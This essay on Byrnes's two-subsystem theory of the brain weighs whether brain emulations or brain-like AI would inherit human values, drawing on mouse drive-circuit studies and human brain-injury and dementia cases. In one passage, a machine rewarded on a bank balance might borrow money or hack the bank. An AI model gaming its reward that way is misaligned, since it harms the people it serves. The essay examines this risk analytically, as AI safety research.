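Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that they send out more or less random signals at first and become useful only with experience. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, another post in his series, he argues that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions) all work this way. Together with a few smaller structures, they form what he calls the learning subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Genes provide this subsystem's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not what it learns.

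The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape looming overhead and makes them run. A mouse that had to learn this response from experience might be killed before it did. Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems* that evolution could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex, because the escape response needs a fixed place to connect and genes cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will learn to recognise hawks. The steering subsystem therefore has its own, cruder vision.

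It also sends the reward signals that the rest of the brain learns from. A squirrel's cortex is broadly like a person's, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts, while the person gets one for things like gaining other people's respect.

In Byrnes's theory, circuits called Thought Assessors link learned concepts, such as a colleague, to innate reactions. He expects most of them to lie in the striatum and to work by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Asterisk's essay on the theory uses laughter as an example. A baby laughs at being tickled, which combines mild signs of danger with overall safety. As the child grows, an assessor learns which other situations lead to laughter, and eventually a joke about the headmaster is enough to trigger it. The details of the theory are far from validated, according to the essay.

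Suppose the theory is right and a team copies an adult's cortex and striatum without the hypothalamus and brainstem. When the copy sees a crying child, its assessors predict a pang of sympathy, as they did in the original person. The pang doesn't come, because the copy has nothing that could produce one. Since the assessors learn from what happens, they would presumably stop predicting the pang after a while, though the copy would still know that the child was unhappy.

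### Why ability could come first

If one patch of cortex works much like another, researchers who thoroughly understood one patch would be most of the way to understanding them all. But they would have to study the drives one by one if each has its own circuit.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not been through peer review, find this contrast in recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases sort neurons by which genes are active in them and distinguish thousands of types. Different regions of the cortex reuse largely the same types, with modest local variations, whereas most of the small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as a power law, which has the general form:

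*T* = *kN*ᵇ

Here *T* is the number of cell types in a region, *N* is the number of neurons and *k* is a constant. The exponent *b* is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. With invented exponents of 0.1 and 1.2, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.3 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

A brain can therefore gain learning capacity by adding more cells of the kinds it already has. According to Chen and Macosko, our ancestors' cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years, mainly through such additions. Across species, Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, accounts for 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. Engineers might be able to enlarge a working model of the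 cortex in the same way.

If a brain had a thousand similar patches of cortex and a thousand dissimilar drive circuits, researchers who studied ten of each might know most of what they needed about the cortex but 1% of what they needed about the drives.

The imbalance also affects a team that tries to copy a scan without understanding it. The team has to infer each neuron's electrical properties from recordings of similar neurons. A few good recordings might be enough for millions of cortical cells, but each rare type in the hypothalamus would need its own. Byrnes doubts that copying without understanding would get far in any case. He notes that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed by simulating a chip transistor by transistor.

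Mistakes in the drive circuits would be easy to miss. In discussing brain disease, Chen and Macosko point out that most cell types in the steering subsystem are extremely rare. A patient who lost 30% of one type might lose only a few hundred neurons, too few for ordinary counting methods to detect. A copy of a human brain could lack those few hundred neurons and still include nearly all the rest.

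The atlases are good evidence that the two kinds of region differ. The two-subsystem interpretation has less independent support, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank him for help during the writing. A count of cell types also doesn't show how many of them matter to kindness. Much of the brainstem's variety of cell types serves jobs like swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence.

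Researchers might work out the cortex's learning algorithm before they understand the brain's drives. The algorithm has no goals by itself, and Jeff Hawkins, who is trying to reverse-engineer the cortex, argues in his book *A Thousand Brains* that this makes the work safe. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits may be a bit mean, the cortex is like a map sitting on a table. Byrnes replies in *Two subsystems* that nobody plans to leave it there. To get useful work out of the algorithm, people must attach some source of reward, and the easiest to write is a measure of whatever they want done, such as the balance of a bank account. This would work well while the machine's abilities were limited, but a more capable machine might raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. Its builders would not have needed to reproduce sympathy, and would not have known how.

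### Experiments on single drives

Experiments on mice show that a small group of neurons can have a large effect on a social drive. In a study of something like loneliness, cited by Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard kept mice alone for a time and found that they were unusually sociable when reunited with others. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus, active while the mice were alone, promotes the search for company. Another group, which became active when they were reunited, signals that the mouse has had enough. The mice had to touch one another to satisfy the need.

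Matthews and colleagues (2016), cited by Chen and Macosko, studied a group of dopamine neurons in the brainstem. When they used light to activate these neurons, mice preferred company but avoided the place where it had happened, as though the feeling was unpleasant. When they suppressed the neurons in mice that had just been isolated, the usual burst of sociability was weaker. Interventions like these are better evidence than recordings alone because they show that changing the neurons' activity changes behaviour. However, these results concern the desire for company, which is quite different from caring about one's companions.

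Evidence from humans is less precise. Chen and Macosko mention patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that something in or near those structures can set off a complex feeling, but they don't identify the cells responsible, because current can spread to neighbouring circuits.

Some drive circuits also record an animal's experiences. When a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens and makes it more aggressive. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares this connection to a counter. Rats have a similar circuit that increases their appetite for salt if they repeatedly run dangerously low on it. If people have counters like these, a team that attached a standard hypothalamus to a copy of someone's cortex would reset them.

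Researchers have closely studied only a small part of the steering subsystem. In a comment on the 2026 post that argues against emulation research, Byrnes estimates that the subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that a handful of laboratories, such as Dulac's and Dayu Lin's, carefully study about ten more each year. These figures are rough, and he doesn't say how many groups have already been studied. At ten a year, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, although presumably only some of them affect how people treat each other.

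### How uniform the cortex is

Studying a sample of the cortex would be much less useful if its regions worked in fundamentally different ways. They do differ in some respects. Older kinds of cortex have as few as three layers, while the rest usually has six. Cell shapes also vary, and each region has its own pattern of connections.

Byrnes regards these as variations on a single algorithm, like different settings for different parts of an artificial network. His most interesting argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* is that three-layered cortex blends gradually into six-layered cortex. Two unrelated computer programs could not blend like that and still do something useful at every stage in between.

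*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, cites cases in which one brain region takes over another's work. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, it began to process vision. Some blind people use their visual cortex to interpret echoes. Each function does sit in much the same place in nearly everyone, which suggests inborn specialisation, but the consistent layout of the incoming nerves might also explain this. The essay calls the evidence decisive against complex, task-specific circuitry in the cortex. That seems too strong, since a region that takes over a function may still perform it less well than the region that normally does.

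Byrnes's argument can hold even if the cortex uses many different algorithms. If it used twenty, researchers would have to understand twenty regions, which is still far fewer than thousands of drive circuits. A more serious problem is that a sample can show how a patch of cortex is built without showing how it learns. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades and still can't reproduce what it does, so it may be very hard to understand even if it is much easier than the hypothalamus.

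### Whether ability needs social drives

Ability and motivation cannot be completely separated if people's drives direct what they learn. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes accepts that a brain-like machine would need innate curiosity early in its training. He thinks it might also need a drive to pay attention to people and their speech, because with curiosity alone it could go on studying patterns in clouds forever. Human babies seem to have a similar drive in the form of a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces.

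This concession brings the two thresholds closer, but probably not by much. A programmer could use a simple speech detector to reward a machine for listening to speech, without knowing why people enjoy conversation. Once the machine was competent, it would look for new information because that helped it reach its goals, so its makers could perhaps switch off its built-in curiosity. It could also pay close attention to people in order to exploit them. Byrnes gives the example of a couple of high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could make elaborate plans and were more interested in manipulating people than toys, though this is thin evidence.

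Jilk and his colleagues suggested that social drives may be essential to human-like intelligence, and they could still be partly right. Children learn a great deal because they want to join in and to please adults. A machine that only attended to speech might need far more examples to learn as much, which would give its builders a reason to add some social drives. They would naturally choose drives that made it learn faster, such as an urge to imitate, and these might not include compassion.

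### Innate drives and upbringing

People also learn much of their decency. A child has to be told to share and keep promises, and the cortex presumably stores those lessons. If the lessons are enough on their own, a copy of an adult's cortex could behave well without a hypothalamus.

Byrnes thinks moral arguments would seem pointless to a mind that had no innate drive for them to appeal to, even if it could answer exam questions about ethics perfectly. In *Two subsystems*, he compares this to being told that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. If the only reason given were that your ears don't have pebbles in them and should, you would have no reason to obey.

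The example makes it easy to imagine a mind that understands morality and doesn't care about it, but it doesn't show that every motive needs an innate drive to keep it going. A man who has kept his promises for forty years may go on doing so out of habit, whatever made him start. Innate drives alone also can't explain why societies have disagreed so deeply about slavery and revenge, since their members presumably have very similar brainstems.

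Songbirds suggest how drives and upbringing might work together. A young bird has an innate urge to copy an older bird's song, which it memorises and then practises thousands of times. Asterisk's essay describes how dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or strays from it, and how this correction weakens when the bird sings to a mate.

Children may similarly have an innate urge to win the approval of people they admire, and learn from those people what deserves approval. If so, a machine without that urge could gain only knowledge from an excellent upbringing, and the values of a machine with it would still depend on whom it came to admire. For a copy of an adult, the question is whether the person's existing values can outlast the drives that helped form them. Byrnes's theory gives a reason to doubt that they can, though not one based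 on a direct test.

### Mapping the drives first

If the drives will take longest to understand, there is a case for starting on them early. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* explains why better wiring maps would help with the drives much more than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. Like the weights of a trained neural network, it gives only indirect clues to how the learning works. Evolution directly shaped many of the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map of their wiring would come much closer to showing how the drives work.

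Existing data on these regions are patchy. Researchers know the hunger circuits well because they matter to obesity, but they have had less reason to trace most of the others. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, add that the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Byrnes had some part in creating their essay, so it is not entirely independent of his views.

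A complete map would not identify the circuit for compassion, so researchers would use it to choose the most promising cell groups and then study those one at a time, as Dulac's laboratory does. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so a map of a human brain would be best. In 2023 he hoped for one in the 2030s, but by 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones version in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short.

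*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that mapping might do more good than harm if it doesn't try to uncover the brain's learning algorithm, but its author believes this only "a little bit". In the comments, Byrnes agreed that projects to emulate a human brain are harmful by default, but objected to judging all the research that might contribute to them in the same way.

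They disagreed first about how much a wiring map would help people who want to build more powerful AI. The author told another commenter that publishing a map would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and that somebody could take an emulated mouse brain and multiply its cortex. Byrnes responded that a map would add only marginally to what decades of study have already shown about the mouse cortex. He also said that a whole-brain map would be very unlikely to reveal anything about a column of cortex that a smaller study had not measured long before. Byrnes has the stronger argument about the wiring of the cortex. But the author also warns about the spread of tools, and a cheap method for mapping the hypothalamus would probably work on the cortex too.

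They also disagreed about whether knowledge of the drives could make AI safe. Byrnes separates what a machine is rewarded for from how it learns to get the reward. Developers can build powerful AI without much progress on the first, so research on it hardly speeds them up, and it may never happen unless someone does it for safety. The author thought such research was probably harmless because it stayed away from the core of how intelligence works, but that it would fail partly for the same reason. It would miss what happens to values in a mind that can examine and change itself. Byrnes answered that every generation hands the world to the next without first solving that problem. The author pointed out that the next generation is human and so already has human values, while a newly designed mind doesn't start with them.

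The underlying disagreement is about how far to trust such bargains. Many people have accepted slightly faster AI progress in exchange for safety research, and the author thinks the results have been bad enough to justify refusing even offers that look good, just as a buyer who can't tell which car on a used-car lot is sound should go elsewhere, even though one probably is. Byrnes agreed that people should be sceptical but would still judge each proposal on its merits, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

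Byrnes's own theory raises a further difficulty, because it places curiosity and attention to people in the steering subsystem. A map of the drives would therefore include the few that a brain-like machine needs to become capable. He expects developers to find substitutes for those quite easily, and if so, the map would do little to help them build capable machines. A cautious project might also map only the deeper regions, not the cortex, which would be a smaller job because those regions hold so few of the brain's neurons. But if Thought Assessors exist and lie in the striatum, a map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem could show where affection starts without showing how it becomes directed at a particular friend.

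## What brain injury and disease show about intellect without normal motivation

A person would die without a hypothalamus and brainstem, so nobody can remove them to see whether his values survive. But strokes, tumours and dementias sometimes damage the circuits that connect feeling with decisions and leave much of the rest of the brain intact. The clinical literature on these patients has many of the real cases that the 2026 post against emulation research lacked. The cases show fairly clearly that measured intelligence can survive the loss of concern for other people, but it is much more doubtful that they show a capable mind pursuing inhuman goals.

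### Adults who lose their concern for others

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to generate social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. It is cortex, so it belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, but it connects to brainstem regions that carry out the bodily part of an emotion. Damage to it is therefore a little like damaging the connection between the learning and steering subsystems.

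The best-known modern patient is a man called EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was happily married, with two well-adjusted children, and a leader in his community. After surgeons removed a large tumour, he was left with damage to the inner and lower parts of both frontal lobes. His personality changed profoundly, and he lost his respect for social conventions. Doctors had seen this pattern before. According to a review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017), Blumer and Benson coined the term "pseudopsychopathy" in 1975 for patients whose judgement had become terrible although standard tests found little or no loss of intellect.

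*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six such patients, all with adult-onset damage on both sides of the brain. Their IQs were 84, 91, 104, 106, 109 and 143, where the population average is 100. A neuropsychologist used interviews and relatives' reports to rate how far each patient had lost empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). Five of the six, including the patient with an IQ of 143, scored 3 on all three emotions.

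The patients then read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Twelve healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did the same. Some scenarios involved an impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it hits one person instead of five. Others involved a more personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The six patients differed from the others only on the 13 of the 21 personal scenarios that divided or nearly divided opinion. On these they were much more willing than healthy people to do the harm, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds of an answer with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so if healthy people agreed 40% of the time (an invented figure), the patients would agree about 76% of the time.

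In the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients refused every time. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, and relied only on those rules because they lacked the feeling that would normally make them recoil from pushing a man off a bridge.

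These results bear on whether an adult's values could outlast the drives that helped form them. The patients kept enough explicit moral knowledge to reject cruelty in writing, but that knowledge didn't restore their empathy or guilt at home. A copied brain with a similar fault could therefore pass a written test of ethics and still lack empathy and guilt.

Later work mostly agrees with these findings. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies in which patients with frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia were unusually willing to accept harming someone directly for a greater good. However, *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* notes that some studies of brain injury found no such tendency, although the patients gave less mature reasons for their decisions.

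These patients can still act on emotion rather than self-interest. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than others do, which costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. The injury weakens emotions that concern other people, but it can leave a person quicker to lose his temper when frustrated.

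Some kinds of decision even improve. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* found that 17 patients with damage in this part of the brain made less biased choices than 33 healthy people. One of the 17, a man with damage on both sides, had held a fairly demanding job before a brain haemorrhage and developed a disturbed personality afterwards. A team that judged a copy by the quality of its decisions might therefore count this sort of fault as progress.

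### Damage before values have formed

People whose brains are damaged in adulthood have already had decades to learn how to behave. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review, describes two patients, studied by Anderson and colleagues, who lacked that experience. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old. Surgeons removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both recovered well and seemed normal for years.

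By the age of 14, the girl was so disruptive that she had to live in a treatment centre. She stole, lied constantly, attacked people and had no friends, and when she later had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The boy became a young man who ran up large debts, threatened people and committed petty thefts. Neither showed any guilt. Both had attentive, college-educated parents and well-adjusted siblings, and both performed normally on tests of intellect, memory and language. But they reasoned about moral dilemmas as a ten-year-old might, thinking mainly about how to avoid punishment. Adults with similar damage can usually explain what the rules are and why people follow them, but these two had apparently never learned this.

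Anderson and colleagues had also studied more than 25 patients whose frontal damage began in adulthood. Those patients generally did not steal or attack people, and their bad decisions mostly hurt themselves. The review cites further studies in which earlier brain damage did less harm to thinking but more harm to social and moral reasoning. Very early damage is rare, so the evidence on it is thin. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy who was born with a malformation on the left side of this region and had psychiatric and neurological problems. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes an excellent, well-mannered pupil who became quarrelsome and disobedient after an iron bar fractured his skull at the age of nine. As a 40-year-old civil servant,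 he sought help after punching his son in front of the boy's friends.

A copy of an adult's brain would be more like the patients with late damage, because it would start with what the adult had learned. A neuromorphic AI that used the cortex's learning rules but started with no knowledge would be more like the two patients with early damage. Attentive parents were not enough for those two, which supports the proposal by Jilk and his colleagues to give such a machine inborn social drives as well as a good upbringing.

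### People who stop acting for themselves

Other injuries take away motivation of every kind. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a syndrome in which patients hardly move or speak unprompted, lose interest in what they used to enjoy and report that their minds are empty. The neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois called it auto-activation deficit. A patient left alone may stay in the same place all day. He can act when prompted, but the effect is temporary. Many of these patients also have trouble with planning, although some show no cognitive problem. Their initiative tends not to return over the years.

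The usual cause of auto-activation deficit is damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum and the pallidum. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, most cases involve the inner part of the pallidum. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* summarises a scheme by Levy and Dubois that distinguishes this condition from emotional apathy and cognitive apathy. They link emotional apathy to the lower and inner frontal lobes, and cognitive apathy to the outer frontal lobes. According to *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, they think a patient with auto-activation deficit can still process the emotional side of a situation but no longer connects a reward with the behaviour that would obtain it.

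*A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder*, a case report from April 2026, is evidence that these patients' inactivity is not simply due to difficulty moving. Its patient became almost mute and motionless while awake after a stroke in the pallidum on both sides, without the movement problems that usually follow a stroke in the basal ganglia. This is only one case, and the report describes it as unusual.

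A partial copy with a fault like this would wait for instructions. By itself it would pose little danger, so losing human motivation doesn't have to leave a bad motive behind. But it would also be a convenient product, because its owners could prompt it all day and it would do whatever they asked, with no conflicting wishes of its own.

Medicines can have the opposite effect. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that act like dopamine, and a minority of the patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. A man who has never been interested in betting may spend his savings on it and hide the losses from his wife. He can still plan and deceive, and he now does both to satisfy a desire that the drug has strengthened. Of all the clinical evidence, this comes closest to what people fear from a partial copy. But these are ordinary human desires that have become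 excessive, and the patient still has his other attachments.

### Dementia that changes conduct first

Alzheimer's disease usually begins by damaging memory, whereas the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia begins in the frontal and temporal lobes and first changes how a person behaves. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "theft", "arrest" and "violence". They found criminal behaviour that began during the illness in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioural variant and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease. It was the first sign of illness in 14% of the patients with the behavioural variant and 2% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

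The cases also differed in kind. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a grocery shop without paying. She had returned an earlier pie there, and the staff had told her she could exchange it another day. A 59-year-old woman with frontotemporal dementia liked to empty bags of rubbish from a moving car and watch each piece bounce along the road. She also visited someone else's property every day, although she knew she could face prosecution. Liljegren and colleagues note that people with frontotemporal dementia often do fairly well on tests of memory and even of planning and self-control.

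*Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with patients in Sweden whose diagnoses had been confirmed by post-mortem. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 studies, including the Swedish one, with 236,360 patients in all.

| Study | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease | Odds ratio |
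|---|---|---|---|
| Liljegren and colleagues, 2015 | 37% (behavioural variant only) | 8% | 7.2 |
| Liljegren and colleagues, 2019 | 42% | 15% | 3.5, adjusted for age and sex |
| Schroeter and colleagues, 2025 | 42%, average across studies | 12%, average across studies | 5.2 |

The difference is consistent, but its exact size is uncertain. The studies counted public urination and some other indecent acts as criminal, and most of the offences were minor. The Swedish researchers knew each patient's diagnosis when they read the records, so they may have looked harder for misconduct in some patients than in others. In the pooled data, 94% of the patients had Alzheimer's disease, and only 339 belonged to groups diagnosed specifically with the behavioural variant. In the two Liljegren studies, most patients with frontotemporal dementia had no recorded offence.

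Several of the Swedish patients could say, when asked, that what they had done was inappropriate, but they kept doing it and made excuses. Their behavior suggests that a person can lose the motivation to act on their values while still being able to state them.

### Focal loss, diffuse loss and partial copies

Brain damage can be focal, affecting one area and sparing the rest, or diffuse, affecting many areas. A focal injury to the ventromedial cortex can change someone's character without affecting their IQ. Alzheimer's disease is more diffuse and impairs memory and orientation early. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, a 2025 review, offences by people with Alzheimer's tend to result from confusion, and by the late stages people often couldn't organise a crime even if they wanted to.

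Frontotemporal dementia also spreads, so the important factor seems to be which circuits fail first. Within the Swedish group, only 14% of patients whose brains contained deposits of the protein tau had offended, compared with 59% of the others. Liljegren and colleagues think the most likely reason is the location of the damage. Many of the patients with tau had damage centred on the brainstem and other midline structures, while in the others the disease affected the cortex more. This suggests that not every loss of decency comes from damage to the steering subsystem. In an adult, damage to the cortical circuits that use its signals seems to be enough.

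Focal damage can also impair ability more than social motivation. *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, contrasts the ventromedial syndrome with the effects of damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex. The latter damage mainly harms working memory, attention and planning. Ability and social motivation therefore rely on partly separate tissue, and a person can lose either one first.

A partial copy could resemble a focal or a diffuse case, depending on how it falls short. If its makers got every synapse slightly wrong, or replaced each group of neurons with an average, the errors would be everywhere. Ability and motivation would probably fail together, as in advanced Alzheimer's disease, leaving a confused program that nobody could use. In Model 2, this corresponds to capability and value thresholds that lie close together. A copy of the cortex without the structures beneath it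 would have an extremely focal fault, and the thresholds could be far apart, which would make the peak danger much higher.

Real projects would probably start with diffuse errors and correct the ones they noticed, mostly faults in the copy's work. A copy that began like a patient with Alzheimer's disease could therefore end up more like EVR, whose frontal lobe damage impaired his decisions but spared his intelligence. Training is the cheapest way to make these corrections, and experiments on artificial networks show what it tends to restore. On balance, diffuse cases are the better guide to a newly scanned copy, and focal cases to a partial copy that has been made useful.

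The course of frontotemporal dementia roughly resembles the hump in Model 2 in reverse, since the disease starts with a whole brain and gradually damages it. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish register studies of about 90,000 people with dementia. Those with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease committed more crimes than the general population in the years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, the number fell by up to half, to the general level or below. Loss of ability may explain part of the fall, but families also watch people more closely after a diagnosis and may take away their car keys. These studies cannot separate the effects.

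### How much ability is left

A person can have a normal IQ and still lack a normal capacity to get things done. Neither of Anderson's two patients could hold a job or make realistic plans. Both also failed a card game in which some decks pay well at once but lose more in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid those decks, but the two patients kept choosing them, as adults with frontal damage do. If capability includes learning and solving new problems, they had lost a good deal of it, and IQ tests did not detect the loss.

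*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes an even wider gap between test scores and real ability. A viral infection destroyed much of the brain tissue that supports emotion and memory in R, a college-educated man. His intelligence is still in the normal range, but he has profound amnesia for new events. Two of the six patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues also had poor memories, and one could not work out a single rule in a standard card-sorting test.

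Perhaps people need social and emotional signals to plan well. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such signals draw attention to the consequences of a choice before a person has consciously reasoned about it. If so, a copy without them would do its work badly as well as treat people badly, and the capability threshold would lie closer to the value threshold than one would infer from IQ scores. But a machine might be able to plan well with a substitute. In a card-gambling task, a program that kept a running total for each deck would soon stop choosing the losing ones, without feeling uneasy about them.

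Researchers also tend to study patients whose injuries impaired emotion but spared intellect. The six patients in the moral judgement study came from a registry, and all had focal damage. Someone whose injury had destroyed both intellect and compassion would be unlikely to appear in such a study, because researchers could learn little from him about moral judgement. These cases therefore show that brain damage can impair emotion without impairing intellect, but not how often it does.

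Patients also don't usually pursue strange goals with great skill. They become apathetic, impulsive, or both by turns. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes a woman with massive frontal damage who did nothing on her own initiative except eat and play games. Anderson's patients had much in common with psychopaths, but like this woman they would be bad at seizing power, because their aggression was impulsive and they covered up their misdeeds so clumsily that they seemed childish.

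This is only partly reassuring about partial copies. An injury removes motives or disturbs the balance among them, but it doesn't add a new one. The makers of a partial copy would probably give it a goal they chose and then adjust it until it pursued that goal well. No patient has been through anything like that. Patients also have bodies, families and, in most cases, a childhood with an intact brain, all of which may restrain them. A scan of a healthy adult would capture the effects of the childhood, but the copy would not have the family around it, and family members are often the first to notice that something has changed.

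## Coarse copies made capable by training

The makers of a faulty copy could use training to compensate for what it lacks, which no surgeon could do for the tissue EVR lost. If their copy of an accountant kept losing her place in a column of figures, they could adjust the parts of the model they were least sure of until the sums came out right. This kind of gap-filling is the most likely way for a copy too crude to work by itself to become capable. Whether it also made the copy kinder would depend on what the training rewarded.

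### Rewarding performance or likeness

Two models of fly vision from 2024 used training in different ways to fill in what their data lacked. Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's motion-sensing circuits from a connectome. A connectome doesn't give the strength of the synapses or the speed of the cells, so they found these by training the whole model to judge movement in video clips. Cowley and colleagues silenced one type of visual neuron at a time in male flies and recorded how the flies' courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network to show the same changes when they switched off the matching unit. The network learned its internal connections in training rather than having them copied from a fly.

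Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model to perform a task, whereas Cowley and colleagues trained theirs to behave like a fly. The 2026 post against emulation research predicts that teams copying people would mostly train for performance, which is easier to check than decency. There are also many more ways to make a component work than to make it work as it does in a person, so each part that a team trains instead of measuring weakens the claim that the copy has inherited human values. The post describes a process that turns a partial copy into a more capable and less human machine. A team could repeat it with each improved copy, and AI developers could learn from the team's example.

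Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the trained parts affect how a copy treats people, and that training has a 90% chance of leaving each one in a state compatible with decency. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 turn out well is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% for each part, it is about 82%. The argument is therefore strong only if training often leaves parts in states that work but are not compatible with decency, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

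In Model 2, training for performance lowers the capability threshold and leaves the value threshold unchanged. The copied nurse, with her substitute learning rules, is an example of this. Lowering the capability threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise peak danger from 0.67 to 0.94.

Zanichelli and colleagues favour a more careful way to fill the gaps. In small animals, researchers can both map a neuron and record its activity, so they could train a program to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. They could then apply the program to human neurons that nobody can record. Holler and colleagues provided some precedent in 2021, when they showed that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. Because the program is trained to match real cells, this approach should threaten inherited values less. One objection, raised in the 2026 post, is that synaptic strength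 is only one electrical property, and that slower changes in a neuron, over minutes to days, would be much harder to infer. A team that couldn't infer them would be tempted to go back to training the whole copy on its work.

### Putting human values back with human data

Even if training a copy on accounts makes it less human, training it on data from people might make it more human. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses one version of this idea, an embodied digital twin, which is a coarse model of a person's behaviour, body and brain activity that doesn't try to reproduce every circuit. If the twin were accurate enough, it might explore the world safely and generalise from experience as a person does. Its makers would train it on recordings of behaviour and neural activity, give it a virtual body, and then train it further in virtual surroundings. That last step could make the twin less human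 if it rewarded success at tasks.

Several researchers presented related plans at a 2024 meeting in Berkeley, summarised in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024). They hoped this approach, which they called "lo-fi" emulation, would be faster and cheaper than copying a brain in detail. Catalin Mitelut planned to record the brains and behaviour of rodents roaming an open space, then train a model to predict both, much as a language model predicts text. Aurelia Song proposed combining brain-imaging data with wiring maps. Patrick Mineault estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models learn from), and thought there might be nearly enough data for such training.

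A team could combine the two aims in one score for the training to reduce:

total error = task error + *λ* × (difference from human data)

With *λ* = 0, only performance counts. A larger *λ* favours the more human-like of two settings that work equally well. In Model 2, a larger *λ* would also lower the value threshold. If training has already lowered the capability threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, the human data must lower the value threshold from 0.85 to 0.65 just to restore the original gap and bring peak danger back to 0.67.

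The human term can only correct differences that show up in the data. Recordings of clerks at work would show how they answer customers, but not what they would do with control of a bank. Recordings of brain activity could reveal more about motives, but mostly in areas that electrodes or scanners can measure well, and the small, deep groups of neurons behind many drives are among the hardest to record. Pooling recordings from many volunteers would provide more data, but the resulting copy would not match any particular person.

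### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have already tried training a network to behave like people. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each experiment in plain English. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what each participant chose. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

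Binz and colleagues report the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The table converts these values to typical probabilities, so 0.44 becomes exp(−0.44), or 0.64.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
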